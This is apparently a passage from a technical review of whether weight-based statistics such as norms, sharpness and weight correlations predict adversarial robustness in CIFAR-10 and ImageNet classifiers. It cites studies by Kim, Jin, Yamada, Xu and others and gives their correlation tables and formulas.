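| F | Adversarial | 3.4 | 44% |

Any cut-off between 1.2 and 3.0 separates the two kinds of network perfectly. But someone who used the statistic to choose among D, E and F would pick the least robust one.

Studies that compare many networks usually report Kendall's τ. This is the average of a score over all pairs of networks, where a pair scores 1 if the weight statistic and the robust accuracy put the two networks in the same order and −1 if they don't. In the table, 11 of the 15 pairs agree, so τ is 0.47. Among the adversarially trained networks alone, τ is −1. A positive correlation across a mixed collection can therefore come entirely from the difference between standard and robust networks.

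### A test on 1,344 networks

Kim and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight settings, including the architecture (ResNet-18 or one of two WideResNets), the batch size, the use of extra data and the training method. The methods were standard training, ordinary adversarial training, and two variants with different losses, TRADES and MART. Standard training has no attack steps to vary. If it is counted once for each combination of the other settings, the number of combinations matches the total, and 192 of the networks would have received standard training.

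The study compared the networks on 17 measures. Five depend only on weights, although one of them also needs the weights from before training. None measures kernel smoothness or the share of weights near zero, so the study doesn't test those patterns directly.

Kim and colleagues mainly tried to predict the robust generalisation gap, which is a poor substitute for robust accuracy. A standard network gets almost every attacked image wrong in both the training and test sets, so its gap is close to zero. They therefore also reported correlations with robust accuracy, measured with ten-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives τ for all the networks together, then the average τ when the training method is fixed and the other settings vary.

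| Measure | Gap, all | Gap, method fixed | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, method fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.20 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.08 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Distance from initial weights | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Size of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.45 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
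| Loss on attacked training images | −0.78 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.52 |
| Sensitivity to weight noise, attacked images | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

To calculate the path norm, one squares every weight, feeds the network an image made entirely of ones and adds up the outputs.

Across all the networks, none of the five weight-only measures correlates with robust accuracy more strongly than τ = 0.15 in either direction. A measure with a τ of 0.15 orders about 57% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Holding the training method fixed weakens all five correlations with the gap, so part of each came from differences between methods.

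Some of the norms are better predictors when the architecture is held fixed. For the product of Frobenius norms, the correlation with the gap rises from 0.18 to 0.37, and the correlation with robust accuracy rises from 0.07 to 0.22. The logarithm of this product runs from about 50 to 100 in ResNet-18 and from 140 to 200 in one of the WideResNets, so differences across architectures mostly reflect the architecture itself.

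Sensitivity to weight noise behaves much like the invented statistic. It is high when a little random noise in the weights raises the error by ten percentage points. Its correlation with the gap is 0.59 overall but only 0.26 among networks that fit attacked training images reasonably well. It separates robust networks from the others because a standard network already gets nearly every attacked image wrong, so noise can hardly raise its error further.

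Under the same restriction, the path norm's correlation with the gap rises from 0.35 to 0.63, which makes it the most promising of the weight-only measures. But when Kim and colleagues used regression to predict robust accuracy itself, the path norm explained only 7% of the variation, and no weight-only measure explained more than 14%.

The path norm also did poorly on networks from other research groups. Across the RobustBench networks, its τ with the gap was 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on CIFAR-100. Among networks of the same architecture, it averaged 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on CIFAR-100. Kim and colleagues suspect that differences in activation functions and training data explain the weak results.

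Measures used to predict generalisation can also be unreliable under standard training. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures and found none that predicted generalisation in all settings. It also showed that averaging over settings can hide these failures. *Position* (2025) argues that many such measures change a lot after modest changes in training that barely affect how well the network generalises.

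### Correlations among weights

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, extend a 2022 conference paper that brought correlations among weights into adversarial training. These are not the correlations between neighbouring weights that make a kernel smooth. Jin and colleagues treat the weights as random, adding a perturbation u to each layer's trained weights, and ask how the entries of u vary together:

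$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[u u^{\top}]}{\sigma^2}$$

Here σ² is the variance of each entry. If the entries are independent, R is the identity matrix. They prove an upper bound on robust error that gets tighter as the correlations shrink, and then add a training penalty to shrink them.

Calculating R exactly would take too much computation, so Jin and colleagues approximate it using the curvature of the loss, which they split into a part that depends on a layer's inputs and a part that depends on its outputs. They keep only the input part, and only for the last layer. The penalty therefore discourages correlations in a matrix derived from the activations that enter the last layer, and does not measure whether any kernel is smooth or sparse.

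The table shows the gap and the PGD accuracy, measured with a 20-step attack, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at increasing penalty strengths.

| Penalty strength | Gap, points | PGD, test | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.56 | 52.77% | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 8.17 | 53.82% | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 6.39 | 55.11% | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 5.68 | 54.59% | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 5.12 | 54.24% | 46.5% |
| 0.4 | 5.49 | 52.92% | 46.7% |

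A weak penalty raises AutoAttack accuracy by about 1.4 points. But the network with the smallest gap has the lowest AutoAttack accuracy in the table, below that of the network trained without the penalty. Part of the gap closes because the network fits its training images less well.

The penalty's gains under PGD don't always appear under AutoAttack. For a WideResNet that already used two other robustness methods, the penalty raised accuracy under PGD from 59.67% to 61.12% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 56.2% to 55.9%. On vision transformers, however, Jin and colleagues report AutoAttack gains of 0.6 to 3.4 points.

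### How sharply the loss changes with the weights

A sharp loss, the opposite of a flat one, rises quickly when the weights move slightly, whether or not the kernels are smooth.

Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, prove a link between sharpness and adversarial training for a linear classifier under ℓ2 attack. As shown earlier, the worst attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂, so the loss on one example is

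$$\log\Big(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x)+\varepsilon\|w\|_2}\Big)$$

They measure sharpness by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. At the minimum they consider, the loss is flat along w, and in every perpendicular direction its curvature is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\|w\|_2}$$

The sharpness comes from the term ε‖w‖₂, where ε is the attack budget. Moving w a small distance t perpendicular to itself lengthens it by about t²/(2‖w‖₂), and the extra length lets the attacker raise the loss further. For weight vectors of equal length, doubling the budget therefore doubles the sharpness. Random noise has no such effect at the minimum because it doesn't line up with the weights.

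The proof assumes that the loss reaches its minimum separately at every training point, with weights of finite length. This happens only if the attack moves each point exactly onto the decision boundary, which would make the classifier useless under attack. In more realistic cases, the same term still adds curvature, but less for points far from the boundary. The rest of the Hessian changes too. Yamada and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks and found that larger budgets gave both a sharper loss and a larger gap.

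Sharpness is still not a good way to rank networks trained with the same budget. When Kim and colleagues kept the budget at 8/255, the τ between sharpness and the gap was −0.07. Among networks that fit the attacked training images reasonably well, it was −0.26, so the sharper networks tended to have slightly smaller gaps.

Sharpness also depends on the arbitrary scale of the layers. Ibayashi and colleagues remove this dependence by taking the lowest sharpness over all rescalings that leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Their measure rose with the generalisation gap as they shuffled more of the labels in a dataset of handwritten digits. This is an easy test, though, because shuffling labels changes the gap greatly.

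In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) measured sharpness by letting each weight change only in proportion to its own size, which removes the effect of rescaling. Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. In their wider experiments, sharpness mostly correlated with training settings such as the learning rate. These experiments didn't involve adversarial training, but they show that correcting for scale isn't enough to make sharpness a reliable guide to test error.

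Two later measures based on the Hessian look better at first. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, use effective dimensionality, which roughly counts the directions in which the loss is sensitive to the weights:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}$$

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian on test images, and z is a positive constant. An eigenvalue much larger than z adds almost 1 to the sum, and one much smaller adds almost nothing. In each of three architectures, networks with lower effective dimensionality kept more of their clean accuracy under attack, and a linear fit explained at least 73% of the variation.

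These fits seem to combine standard and adversarially trained networks, and the standard networks nearly always had the highest effective dimensionality. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect the difference between the two kinds of training, as in the invented table. Khachaturov and Mullins also removed outliers, most of them poorly trained networks, before fitting the lines.

The scale of the weights may also affect effective dimensionality. Doubling the weights of a batch-normalised layer doesn't change the network's behaviour, but it divides that layer's curvature by four. With z = 1, an eigenvalue of 1 would then fall to 0.25, and its contribution to the sum would drop from 0.5 to 0.2. Since adversarial training often makes weights larger, it could lower the effective dimensionality without making the network simpler in any useful sense.

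Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, avoid this by combining the size and curvature of each layer k:

$$\text{WCI} = \sum_k \sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2 \;\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)}$$

Tr(Hₖ) is the sum of the layer's Hessian eigenvalues. Doubling a normalised layer's weights multiplies the squared norm by four and divides the trace by four, so the index stays the same. On each of three datasets, the index rose and fell with the robust gap as a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs. But the main experiments follow one network at a time, and many quantities change together during training, especially when the learning rate drops.

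Xu and Zhang also used the index to adjust the learning rate. Final robust accuracy rose from 46.35% to 52.98%, but early stopping, which keeps the best network from a run, would have given 53.04% on the ordinary run. The best network from the adjusted run reached 53.80%, only 0.76 points higher.

### Recognising adversarial training from the weights

Other researchers train a classifier on the weights themselves instead of choosing a statistic by hand. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) infers details of a network's training from its weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) looks for poisoned networks, which have learned to misbehave when an image contains a hidden trigger. It finds that a linear classifier that uses every weight as a feature can usually separate poisoned networks from clean ones.

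No one appears to have published a similar classifier for adversarial training. One would probably work within a single architecture, at least on CIFAR-10, where the kernel survey found clear differences in shape. On ImageNet the survey found almost no differences, so a classifier would need to use something else, such as the 1×1 convolutions.

A linear classifier on raw weights couldn't transfer to a new architecture because it has one coefficient for each weight, and the weights of a network with different layers wouldn't match those coefficients. Reordering a layer's channels, with the matching change in the next layer, also scrambles the classifier's inputs without changing what the network does. Statistics calculated layer by layer avoid both problems, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the typical values of these statistics can differ more between architectures than between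 kinds of training.

The networks trained by Kim and colleagues would allow a direct test. If all 1,344 are available, each architecture has 64 standard networks and 384 adversarially trained ones. A researcher could train a classifier on the ResNet-18s and test it on the WideResNets. Always answering "adversarial" would be right 86% of the time, so the classifier would have to do better than that. It couldn't succeed just by recognising the batch size or the use of extra data, because both kinds of network cover the same combinations of these settings.

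A broader test needs more varied networks. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) notes that most research on classifying weights uses small networks, and it adds four larger collections. They include poisoned ResNet-18s and vision transformers with up to 86 million weights, but the paper doesn't describe any of them as adversarially trained.

### Exposing a defence that only looks robust

Weight norms could make a false defence look more convincing. Multiplying the weights and biases of a standard network's last layer by 1,000 changes neither its answers nor its true robustness, but it may make the outputs extreme enough to mask the gradient, as in the ballot classifiers.

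The change also adds about 14 to the logarithm of the product of squared Frobenius norms, a large increase given the range of 50 to 100 that Kim and colleagues found for ResNet-18. Adversarially trained networks also tend to have larger norms, so anyone relying on PGD, the weight norm, or both would wrongly conclude that this network is robust.

Rescaling the weights would not change a statistic that ignores scale, such as the orthogonality of the filters. Such a statistic could still fail to predict robustness if someone trained a network to score well on it, as happened with the Min-Max property of Shen and colleagues.

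Kim and colleagues used PGD to assess each network's robustness, so their main results can't show whether any measure detects such failures. They also compared PGD with AutoAttack on 30 RobustBench networks. The two attacks gave closely related gaps for 28 of the networks and clearly different gaps for the other two, a discrepancy they left to later work.
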